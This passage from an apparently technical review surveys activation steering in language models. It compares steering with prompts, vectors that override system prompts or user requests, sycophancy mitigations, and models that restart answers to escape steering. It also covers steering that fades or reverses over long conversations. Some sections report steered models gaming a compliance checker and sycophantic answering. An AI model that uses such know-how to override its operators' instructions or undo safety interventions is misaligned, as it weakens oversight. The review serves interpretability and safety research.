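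An operator might still consider the second combination a success, because it eliminated about half or more of the failures that remained with the prompt. Its results are close to Bliss independence, which assumes that steering and the prompt fail independently. After allowing for answers that comply without either intervention, Bliss independence predicts 88%, 83%, 85% and 95% for the four models, all within about 1.5 points of the actual figures. The results therefore show interference in log-odds but independence under Bliss's definition. Results for individual instructions would help to choose between these readings, because averaging over easy and hard instructions can itself distort the log-odds.

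The combination also made the text less coherent. For Mistral-7B, a judge model's coherence rating (0 to 100) fell from 81.5 with the prompt alone to 75.5 with the token-specific vector added. In the other models, the rating fell by between 0.2 and 4.1 points. The losses from prompting and steering were close to additive, so a team that combines the two should expect both losses.

### Why a prompt acts more strongly on some tokens

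Heyman and Vandeputte developed the token-specific method after measuring how a prompt changes a model's hidden states. They took an answer the model had written under a steering prompt, ran it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted the hidden states at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy produced large differences at some tokens and hardly any at others. If prompting worked like ordinary steering, the differences would be equally large at every token.

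Their replacement for the constant vector is

h′ = h + α·λ(h)·z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The function λ uses the current hidden state to determine how much of the vector to add at that token. The researchers learned w, b and z from successful prompted answers. For the results in the table, they trained the method to make those answers more likely. In another version, they trained it to reproduce the prompt's hidden states.

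This may explain why one vector complements a prompt and the other partly duplicates it. Suppose an answer's format depends on a single token, where the model needs a push of 3 points. A prompt supplies 2.5 points there, and a constant vector adds 1 point at every token. Neither is enough alone, but together they supply 3.5 points. A token-specific vector that supplies 3.5 points at that token is enough without the prompt, so combining it with the prompt helps less. The constant vector also pushes on tokens that don't need it, which can damage the text.

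A prompt can also contain information that the vector lacks. Five of the 12 types of formatting instruction need a detail such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "multiple sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found a similar limit when it compared steering alone with prompting alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting scored 87.9, but on imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper suggests that steering struggles to supply knowledge that isn't already active in the context. A prompt naming the person could supply it, but these results don't cover steering and prompting together.

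Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each steering method's hidden states were from those produced by a prompt. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the states were further from the prompted ones than with no steering at all. The states moved closer again in later layers, and the researchers think this is because the model partly reverts to its default processing. The vector's effect on the answer may therefore differ from its effect at the layer where it was added, whether or not the prompt calls for the same behavior.

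### When steering opposes the prompt

In the Llama 2 experiment, steering against a behaviour sometimes removed nearly all the influence of a system prompt written to elicit it. Without steering, the survival-instinct score was 0.52 with the prompt for the behaviour and 0.26 with the prompt against it. With steering at m = −1, the scores were 0.29 and 0.28. The prompt for myopic reward raised the myopic-reward score from 0.49 to 0.81 without steering, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 with it.

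Measured in log-odds, steering against the behaviour had a larger effect with this prompt than without it in six of the seven cases. The exception was hallucination, where the prompt had barely worked on its own.

The reverse combination was less successful. Steering towards corrigibility raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83 without a system prompt, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 when the prompt asked for the opposite. For survival instinct, the same kind of prompt made almost no difference to the vector's effect. An operator therefore can't assume a vector that overrides one instruction will override another, even in the same model at the same strength.

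Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tested such conflicts in programming. They built vectors for five pairs of languages or libraries, such as Python and C++, and steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards one option in a pair while the prompt explicitly asked for the other. A separate model judged which option the code used.

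Steering often overrode the request, but the results depended on the model and the target:

| Model | Ability to override the request |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Strongest overall, with the largest differences between targets |
| CodeGemma-7B | Strong for several of the common pairs |
| Llama3.1-8B | More moderate, with the same pattern |

Steering imposed Python, PyTorch, TensorFlow, NumPy and C++'s standard template library more easily than the less common Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. The vectors for the rarer libraries may be worse, but equally good vectors would produce the same pattern if the model was already less likely to use those libraries. Suppose that when the prompt states no preference, a model's log-odds are +3 for using Python and −3 for using CuPy. If a request for the alternative subtracts 5 and steering adds 4, the model would use Python 88% of the time and CuPy 2% of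 the time, even though steering changed the log-odds equally. Researchers would have to compare the change in log-odds for each target to distinguish these explanations.

The judge checked only which language or library the code used, so code that didn't work could count as a success. In a separate test with neutral prompts, Rahman and colleagues raised the steering strength from 1 to 4.5. The model used the intended plotting library more often, but its answers also became repetitive or incomplete.

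### Choosing which of two instructions wins

In those experiments the vector competed with an instruction. A vector could instead make the model follow an operator's system prompt whenever a user contradicts it. Such a vector would have to represent the authority of the system prompt, regardless of the prompt's content.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to build a steering vector from social cues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often ignored the system prompt but readily followed a claim that most professionals recommended something. Zeng averaged the hidden states for prompts with such claims, subtracted the average for prompts in which system and user instructions conflicted, and added the difference to the hidden states for new conflicting prompts.

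In the main case study, the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions for answering a question about China's capital, one asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. When the system prompt requested the short answer, both Zeng's vector and a random vector of the same length shortened the answer at high strengths. When the user requested the short answer, Zeng's vector again shortened it, which was now the wrong result. Answers with the random vector showed no such trend and stayed at around one word.

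Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role. A vector that only shortens text would produce the same pattern, and one question isn't enough to rule that out. Zeng also found that the directions distinguishing system from user conflicts had little in common with those for social cues, so there was little reason to expect the vector to transfer.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, had more success by learning steering directions directly from conflicts between system and user instructions. They first tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English and answering in Spanish. The models followed each kind of instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the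 model. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, so the researchers chose it for steering.

The researchers used four of the conflicts, placing each instruction once in the system prompt and once in the user's message. For each conflict, they trained a classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. Adding the average of the four classifiers' directions at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. At a slightly lower strength, the average direction reached 40%, while the four individual directions reached only 11 to 26%. Another direction separated the two outcomes best but reached just 16% when used for steering, so a direction that predicts the outcome well may be poor at changing it.

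Compliance averaged 53%, but it exceeded 65% in six of the eight arrangements and stayed close to zero in the other two. The model mostly obeyed the system prompt when it asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, a structured data format, but not when these requests were swapped. A vector that represented the system prompt's authority should have worked in both cases.

Some answers also satisfied the checking script without properly following the instruction. In one example, the system prompt required the present tense, but the user demanded the past tense and asked for ways to save money. The steered model switched to the future tense and told the user that no practical ways existed. The script counted this as compliant because the answer had too few past-tense verbs. In another example, the model began with "Hello" as required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation and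 gave a shortened explanation of photosynthesis.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues excluded broken text from their compliance rate after one setting reached 28% compliance even though 98% of its answers were stuck in repetition. That filter would miss the future-tense answer, which was grammatical but useless. Evaluations of steering strong enough to override an instruction should also measure whether the model still answers the question.

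### A user's wrong suggestion as a two-by-two test

With sycophancy, an additive effect would be disappointing. Suppose the model scores the correct answer 3 points above a wrong one, but 2 points below it when the user endorses the wrong answer. A vector that adds 2 points in both cases gives leads of 5 and 0, so the user's opinion still shifts the lead by 5 points. The developer wants a vector that specifically reduces the user's influence, which might leave the first lead at 3 and raise the second from -2 to 2, an interaction of +4.

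In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) built a vector for this purpose. They presented the same factual questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion and averaged the difference in hidden states at the last prompt token. While tuning, they applied each candidate vector to both versions, but chose the layer and strength that most increased the correct answer's lead when the suggestion was present. Both vectors in the invented example could do well by that standard.

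Published accuracy and the rate at which answers changed under user pressure allow a rough two-by-two comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer or expressed doubt about the correct one. The estimates in the third column are the accuracy multiplied by the share of answers that did not change, assuming that both figures describe similar questions.

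| Intervention | Correct without pressure | Correct under pressure (estimate) | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 32% | – |
| Steering | 76% | 35% | +0.2 |
| Assertive system prompt | 73% | 43% | +0.7 |
| Reflective system prompt | 66% | 54% | +1.5 |

The assertive prompt told the model to put truth above the user's approval, and the reflective one told it to check a claim before agreeing. Both protected the answers better than steering did, but made the model less accurate when there was no pressure. Steering reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 62% to 22%, even though it looks almost harmless in this comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, neither steering nor the reflective prompt did much to change the effect of the wrong suggestions and doubts used here.

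Shapira and colleagues tested the vector and the prompts separately, so it remains unclear whether adding steering to a good prompt would help. They found that mitigations that made a model less responsive to users also made it less responsive to sources described as reliable. A complete evaluation would therefore also vary the source of the claim, to check that the model can still accept a justified correction.

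Their main experiment measured this with a weight edit that set to zero 1,000 weights chosen because they supported sycophantic answers. They recorded how far a claim in the context moved the log-odds before and after the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a user's wrong suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.6 before the edit and 3.6 after it, an interaction of −2.0. For a correct answer from a reliable source, the figures were 6.1 and 2.9, an interaction of −3.3. The edit reduced the influence of the context as intended, but it weakened useful corrections more than bad suggestions.

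Removing random weights of similar size hardly changed how often the model gave in to users, so the result wasn't due to general damage. The edited model could also still learn arbitrary labels from examples. The edit therefore weakened the model's response to claims about the answer more than its response to context in general.

### Samples that move the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, the thesis compared the scores of the two possible answers with and without steering. The scores moved in the intended direction on average, but they moved in the opposite direction for 29 to 43% of questions, depending on the prompts used to build the vector. In individual sets, the share ranged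 from 3% to 50%.

Those prompts came in seven types, some of which added an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or both. No type consistently produced the best vector, although richer prompts might have been expected to capture the behaviour more clearly. Vectors for the same behaviour differed greatly, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions.

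Instructions made the training differences more consistent. With instructions and no answer at the end of the prompt, a vector from ten pairs was usually almost the same as one from the full data. The vectors still didn't steer more reliably. This may be because all the training prompts share the instruction, so the vector captures the effect of receiving an instruction as well as the behaviour it describes.

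The thesis offers a geometric explanation for why steering was more reliable for some behaviours than others. It was more reliable when the differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the hidden states for the two answers were well separated along the vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average doesn't suit many of the individual questions, even when more data makes that average more precise.

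All of the vectors were tested with the same plain prompt, so these results don't show whether a system prompt changes which questions move the wrong way. On individual questions, success with one vector correlated only weakly with success with another, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. A study that combines steering with different prompts should therefore report the share of questions that move the wrong way in each context, as well as the average.

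### When the model corrects itself

When generating free text, a model may start to follow the steering and then abandon it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday tasks and simple mathematics while steering them towards unrelated concepts. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into features that people can often interpret. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering remained active throughout.

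Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered answers. Four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The method only counted explicit restarts, so it would have missed a smaller model that returned to the topic without comment.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. The first attempts were about as bad as before, so the prompt didn't stop the vector from affecting the initial answer. Roughly half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so corrections rose because the model tried again more often.

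The model might correct itself because it detects the added vector, or because it reacts to the strange text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into an unsteered model and let it continue. This model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched test with steering still on, the model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. The text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

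After a restart, the relevant text the model just wrote also helps keep it on topic. The researchers scored three kinds of steered text for relevance. A fresh answer scored 8.7, a continuation of a relevant passage from an unsteered model scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. They conclude that recent context explains only about half of the recovery. But the third group included only successful corrections, which probably raises its score relative to the other two.

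Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to restarts. Switching off 26 features linked to whether an answer matched its question reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features didn't reduce successful corrections. The 26 features had mixed meanings, so McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring system. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction increased restarts but not the rate of success.

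A prompt that encourages self-correction could undermine steering used for safety, because the model might correct the effects of a useful intervention as if they were mistakes. That hasn't been tested. All of these experiments used irrelevant concepts at strengths chosen to spoil the first answer. But a vector that makes a model more honest might never produce text that looks wrong enough to correct.

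## Steering over long answers and many conversation turns

Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself within a single answer. In a conversation, steering has to work over many answers, and each answer becomes context for the next. It can fail in three ways: the behaviour fades, the text degenerates, or the behaviour persists after the operator no longer wants it. Researchers need to know which has happened, because they should steer more if the behaviour fades and less if the text degenerates.

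### How repeated steering builds up

A vector added at every token influences each new token in three ways. The new token receives the vector directly, attends to the altered cache entries of earlier tokens, and follows text that the steered model has already written.

A simplified calculation shows how the cache can amplify steering over a long answer. Suppose the vector shifts each state by m, a share s of every token's attention goes to steered tokens, and each later layer adds c times the average shift it reads from the cache. Each of these layers then multiplies the shift by 1 + c·s. With c = 0.05 and 20 layers, the final shift is about 1.1m when 10% of the attention goes to steered tokens and 2.4m when 90% does. A steering strength that suits the first few words may therefore be too high a few hundred tokens later.

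In this calculation, the build-up is limited because s can't exceed 100%. After a short prompt, it would be nearly complete by the end of the first answer. The effect of the generated text has no such limit. Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and a loop in one answer can carry over into the next. If a conversation keeps getting worse for many turns, the text is therefore a more likely cause than the cache alone.

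A system prompt has the opposite problem. The operator states it once, and its tokens then compete for attention with a growing conversation. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, each of which attracts five times as much attention as an ordinary token. The prompt receives 25% of the attention after 300 tokens of conversation, but only 1.6% after 6,000. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a steering method that imitates instructions, cites this loss of attention as the reason an instruction given once loses its effect over a conversation, a problem researchers call prompt drift. The model's own replies may slow the drift or speed it up, since they act as in-context examples of following the instruction or ignoring it.

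### A vector and a system prompt over 20 turns

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in conversations with Qwen3-8B, using five AxBench concepts, such as islands and mathematical operations, and 30 conversations per method. Each conversation began with an ordinary request and continued with 19 fixed questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. A reply passed if it scored at least 1 out of 2 on AxBench's concept and fluency ratings.

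Besides contrastive activation addition, the researchers tested their own method, which tries to remove everything but the concept from the steering vector. It subtracts the average hidden state over all concepts from the average for the target concept, then filters the difference, keeping only the part in directions where the target concept's hidden states vary more than those of the other concepts. In a separate test, they deliberately skewed the training texts towards one topic. The vector's cosine similarity with that topic was 0.85 without the filtering step and 0.07 with it.

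The table shows the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

The concept appeared less often over time with the system prompt, though the text stayed fluent. With contrastive activation addition, the concept kept appearing, but the text broke down, mostly into repetition loops. By the end, four-fifths of the replies that contained the concept were no longer fluent. The filtered vector's output also became less fluent, but it was much more fluent to begin with.

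Because the unsteered model rarely mentioned the concept at the start or end of the conversation, the table also shows how each method's effect on the concept changed with length. In log-odds, the effect of contrastive activation addition stayed the same, while the system prompt's effect shrank by 1.4. An operator who measured only how often the concept appeared would conclude that contrastive activation addition worked as well at the end of the conversation as at the start.

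The filtered vector overtook the system prompt in the last three turns, 80% to 71%, but the evidence is weak. Those turns contain only 90 replies per method, so the gap is about eight replies, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. The judge also stopped rating relevance to the question after the first turn, so a fluent reply about islands could pass even if the user had asked about something else.

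Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for each steering method on the first turn, so the two vectors may differ in strength as well as in content. A vector with less irrelevant content may convey the concept at a lower strength. Two other methods stayed fluent for all 20 turns, which is easier when steering has little effect, and they put the concept into at most 9% of replies.

### Stating the concept once or in every turn

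The method in *DIAL* replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network, an adapter, that reads the instruction and decides how to change each hidden state. Its training target combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction in the prompt:

log p(next token) = (1 − α)·log p(without instruction) + α·log p(with instruction) + constant

At α = 1, this is the same as prompting. At α = 2, the instruction has twice its usual effect on the log-odds between any two tokens. The adapter changes a state only if the state has not already moved far enough in the chosen direction, so the size of the change varies by token.

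For the conversation test, the researchers joined separate AxBench requests into one ten-turn conversation per concept. The prompt named the concept only in the first user message, while the adapter ran at every token with α = 2. The prompt's concept score fell from 1.44 out of 2 in the first turn to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, when an unsteered model scored 0.16. The adapter's score fell from 1.55 to 1.13 and then 0.69 over the same turns, so steering at every token slowed the decline but did not stop it.

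The prompt lost most of its effect in a single turn, which is too sudden for a gradual loss of attention to explain fully. The model may have applied the instruction in the first user message only to the first request. In the 20-turn test, the instruction was in a system prompt and called for the concept "throughout your responses". The follow-up questions in that test also referred back to replies that already contained the concept, which would help keep it in the conversation. These differences could explain why the user-message prompt had almost no effect after ten turns, while the system prompt still worked in 71% of replies after 20.

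Repeating the prompt in every user message raised the concept score in the tenth turn from 0.20 to 1.27, and adding the adapter raised it to 1.62. The score was 0.16 without steering and 0.69 with the adapter alone. If the adapter ran at the same strength in both settings, the interaction is −0.18, meaning that the repeated prompt and adapter together raised the score by 0.18 less than the sum of their separate gains. Because the score can't exceed 2, a shortfall of this size could appear even if the underlying effects were additive.

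The adapter had learned only from single-turn requests, so the researchers trained a second version with one to four unrelated turns placed before half of the requests. Its overall AxBench score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the first version's had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth. The extra training tripled the compute, from 4 to 12 GPU-hours. A LoRA version that read the concept from a line at the start of its first reply scored only 0.12 in the tenth turn, even after the same training. Training with long contexts therefore helped only when the model received the concept again at every token.

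### Steering only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found that the steering effect did not fade over a long answer. The experiments steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, away from doubt, defined as paragraphs whose first sentence contains a word like "Wait" or "Hmm". These paragraphs often recheck earlier work. The steering vector had the same magnitude as the hidden state, but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5% of the tokens.

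Without steering, 42% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs and 47% of the 31st to 50th began with doubt. With steering, the rates were 0.4% and zero. With random vectors of the same length added in the same places, they were 40% and 43%. The steered rates are so close to zero that we could miss a modest weakening of the effect between the early and late paragraphs. But a large weakening is unlikely, because if the effect had halved in log-odds, about 6% of the late paragraphs would have begun with doubt.

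Vitenko also measured the effect of the altered cache entries alone. Vitenko took 789 answers that the model had written under steering, 1.9 million tokens in total, and ran them through the model again with and without the vector. Using identical text in both runs separated the cache's effect from the influence of what the model had written. Tokens directly after a steered paragraph break changed greatly in probability. The vector could affect the remaining tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of them changed in probability by less than about 20%.

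### What could explain the disagreement

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Xenos and colleagues | *DIAL* | Vitenko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered tokens | Every generated token | Every token, by varying amounts | Paragraph breaks only |
| Length | 20 replies | 10 replies | Up to 50 paragraphs of one answer |
| Basis for tuning or training | First turn | Single-turn requests | Complete answers |
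| Measure of success | Concept and fluency | Concept, relevance and fluency | No English doubt word in a paragraph's first sentence |
| Main change over time | Fluency falls | Concept fades | Doubt stays suppressed |

The most obvious possible explanation is the number of steered tokens. When 95% of the cache comes from unsteered states, steering effects have little chance to accumulate there, and the replay test confirms that they accumulated little. Nobody has run the same test on conversations steered at every token, where the cache could contribute far more.

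Sparse steering can still produce unstable text. When Vitenko reversed the vector to encourage doubt, still at paragraph breaks and at the same strength, 55% of answers ran to the length limit, compared with under 1% without steering. Removing a habit probably leaves a model writing fairly ordinary text, but adding something, as all the concept experiments tried to do, can be self-reinforcing. For example, each new doubt gives the model something else to check.

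How the steering strength is tuned also matters. A strength chosen on the first turn can be close to the point where text breaks down, and contrastive activation addition produced fluent text in only 65% of its early replies. Vitenko also tested strengths on complete answers, which averaged 3,700 tokens without steering, before choosing one. A strength that made the text collapse halfway through would have lowered accuracy and probably been rejected.

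The measures of success also differ. Vitenko checked for doubt just after each steered token, where the vector acts most directly, whereas a concept has to persist through a whole reply, most of which depends on text the model has already written. The doubt measure also misses checks written in other languages, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems.

The adapter's fading needs a different explanation, since a fixed vector kept the concept present in the output during the 20-turn test. An adapter sets the steering strength based on the current hidden state, and a long conversation produces states unlike those it was trained on. The success of the long-context version supports this explanation. A fixed vector avoids this problem because it adds the same amount in any context, but it also keeps steering after the text has begun to loop.

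One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would apply the same vector either at every token or only at paragraph breaks, and after each turn they would either keep the cache or recompute it from the same text without steering. If recomputing the cache restored fluency, that would suggest the altered states had caused the loops, whereas loops that continued would suggest the text itself was the cause.

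### Steering only at the start

If steered states and steered text both carry an effect forward, a brief intervention might be enough. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Token Can Be Enough* with Prefix Steering, which adds a vector only at the last prompt token or at a few tokens starting there.

They begin by asking when changing an existing token can have the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt. For one attention head, the output is

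Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where vⱼ is the value of token j and aⱼ is its weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one. An extra prompt token p adds aₚvₚ to the top and aₚ to the bottom. Steering can match this by making the last existing token n stand in for both tokens, with a weight of aₙ + aₚ and a value equal to their weighted average.

Suppose the last token has weight 2 and value 1, the prompt token has weight 6 and value 5, and the other tokens have a total weight of 8 and a value of 0. With the prompt token, the head outputs (2 + 30)/16 = 2. Without it, steering can produce the same output by changing the last token's weight to 8 and its value to 4, since 32/16 is also 2.

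Changing a token's hidden state normally changes both its key and its value. Zhu and Zhu prove that an added vector can match a prompt if some direction changes how well the token's key fits the query without changing its value. They also prove that one vector added at several tokens can likewise match a prompt of several tokens.

The match is exact only for certain queries. A later token with a different query might have given the prompt token a weight of 2 instead of 6, and the altered token may not adjust in the same way. The error grows at most in proportion to the new query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. Each additional prompt token or steered token tends to shrink that set. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors grew with this distance and generally with the number of tokens.

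The proof covers one attention head in one layer and assumes the other hidden states stay fixed. A single vector might not work for several heads at once. For their behavioural tests, Zhu and Zhu instead used ordinary difference-of-means vectors, which pointed partly in the same direction as the vectors constructed in the proof.

Researchers tested steering in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it reduced accuracy on general questions less. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some cases.

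The answer formats are the best evidence that an effect can outlast the steering. The model had to solve a mathematics problem and then put the answer on a final line in the required form, up to 4,096 tokens after the steering had stopped. The first word may be enough to explain why refusals persist, because a model that has written "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse, but it is a less convincing explanation for the format of a last line.

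Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered states or the generated text sustain the effect. Vitenko's replay method could also help test this by removing the altered cache entries partway through an answer while keeping the text. If the answer kept its format, the text alone would have been enough to maintain it from that point on.

If the cache carries the effect, Prefix Steering should suffer from the same drift as a prompt, because a few altered entries have to compete with a growing context. Another result in the paper makes this easier to quantify. To match a vector of strength λ at many tokens, a vector at a single token needs a strength of about

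λ × (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to the single token)

If the steered tokens together receive 40 times as much attention as the single one, the single vector has to be 40 times as strong to match their effect. That ratio rises as steered text accumulates, so no fixed strength at the start can match continuous steering at every length. The experiments covered single answers, not conversations.

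### Schedules that weaken steering over time

Instead of stopping abruptly, an operator can reduce the strength gradually. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this because constant steering made Gemma-2 models repeat single words, such as "Since", when they should have been solving mathematics problems. The strength at token t is

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

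where ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, which fits Xie's description of the settings for the smaller model, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and below 1 by the ninth. In practice this is close to Prefix Steering. Xie used no decay for formatting instructions such as writing in lowercase, which the model has to obey throughout the answer.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering only a short prefix with four alternatives: linear decay, exponential decay and two methods that adapt the strength to the model's current state. The alternatives gave more control in several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. Their exponential schedule multiplies the strength by e^(−t/128), which leaves 37% after 128 tokens and 2% after 512. With 300-token replies, steering on that schedule would almost vanish before the end of the second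 reply unless it restarted with each turn.

Whether a schedule should restart depends on the failure it is meant to prevent. Xenos and colleagues suggest decay for conversations longer than 20 turns. Decay might have reduced the loops that contrastive activation addition produced, but it would probably have worsened the fading in the ten-turn test. A schedule that steers less when repetition rises and more when the concept disappears would suit both cases better than one that depends only on time.

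### When the behaviour outlasts its use

None of these experiments directly tested whether steering persists where the operator no longer wants it. Persistence makes Prefix Steering attractive, but if a user changed the subject, a concept that appears in 98% of replies after 20 turns could become a nuisance.

Vitenko's results suggest that this can reduce accuracy within a single answer. The vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones, and it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems by 7 percentage points, from 50%. The lost checks may not be the only cause. Vitenko tried skipping steering wherever a classifier predicted that a useful check was about to begin. This preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at the same share of paragraph breaks, chosen at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

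Switching steering off removes the vector's direct effect, but the altered cache entries and the text written under steering remain. An operator can recompute the cache by processing the conversation again without steering, but the earlier replies will still act as examples of the old behaviour. To measure how long the behaviour lasts, researchers could switch steering off halfway through a conversation, change the topic, and compare three versions: one that keeps the old cache, one that recomputes it, and one in which an unsteered model wrote the earlier replies.

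## Conversations that reverse the effect of steering

A conversation can reverse the effect of steering. This is worse than fading, because steering that fades over a long conversation still pushes the model the right way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the same vector pushed a model's answers one way with no context and the opposite way after a conversation. Most of the paper is a search for the cause inside the model. They tracked a direction that separated true answers from false ones and found that a conversation could swap the two sides.

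### Tracking a direction through a conversation

The researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and sets of yes-or-no questions balanced between the two answers. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. They added each question to the context twice, once answered Yes and once No, and recorded the hidden state at the answer. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given.

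They then trained a linear classifier on the generic questions. It gives each answer a score φ, which is higher the more the answer looks true. The margin score adds up the differences over all questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. The margin would be near zero if the model had only stopped distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a clearly negative margin means that false answers now score higher overall.

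In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two example questions with false answers followed. The classifier's margin between true and false answers shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. A similar direction for ethical answers also reversed. But the model's behaviour had reversed too, and its accuracy on generic facts fell from 99% to 12%. Such a reversal can mislead, because the classifier might have learned which answer the model would give, which is nearly always the true one when there is no context.

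To rule this out, the researchers retrained the classifier on generic questions with no context and after the opposite-day prompt, labelling the true answers as true in both cases. A classifier that tracked only the model's likely answer would get about half of these examples wrong, so the new direction had to track something that stays tied to the true answer even when an instruction flips the model's behaviour.

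### What reversed and what held

The researchers tested the new direction on two conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers put the transcripts into its context as if it had.

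In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Model identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
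| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than results about a model's experiences, because people can dispute what counts as a true answer about those experiences. The damage in the chakras conversation also extended to identity questions.

The stability of the generic questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose which layer to analyse partly by how well the classifier handled generic questions in these same conversations. That favours a layer where those questions stay stable. However, the reversal on topic questions appeared in nearly every layer where the classifier worked.

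### Which features of a conversation matter

The reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the model's replies. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness discussion and let Gemma write its own replies, they got much the same result.

In another transcript, two copies of Gemma argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swings back and forth depending on which side Gemma is playing. Both sides' arguments are in the context throughout, so the content alone can't explain the swings.

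Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed it only somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues think models adapt more when the context suggests that they have played a role than when the fiction is explicit. But each story was a single reply, whereas the conversations contained several replies in character, which could also explain the difference. Testing a story told over many turns would help separate the two explanations.

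A correction at the end of the chakras conversation partly undid the change. The user told the model it was under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, which it then criticised. The margin for chakras questions moved back towards the true answers but didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, though accuracy on them stayed at about 95%.

The reversal also seems to depend on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion-parameter one, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The smallest model may represent concepts more stably, or it may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, so the researchers couldn't test it on the conversations.

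### The steering test

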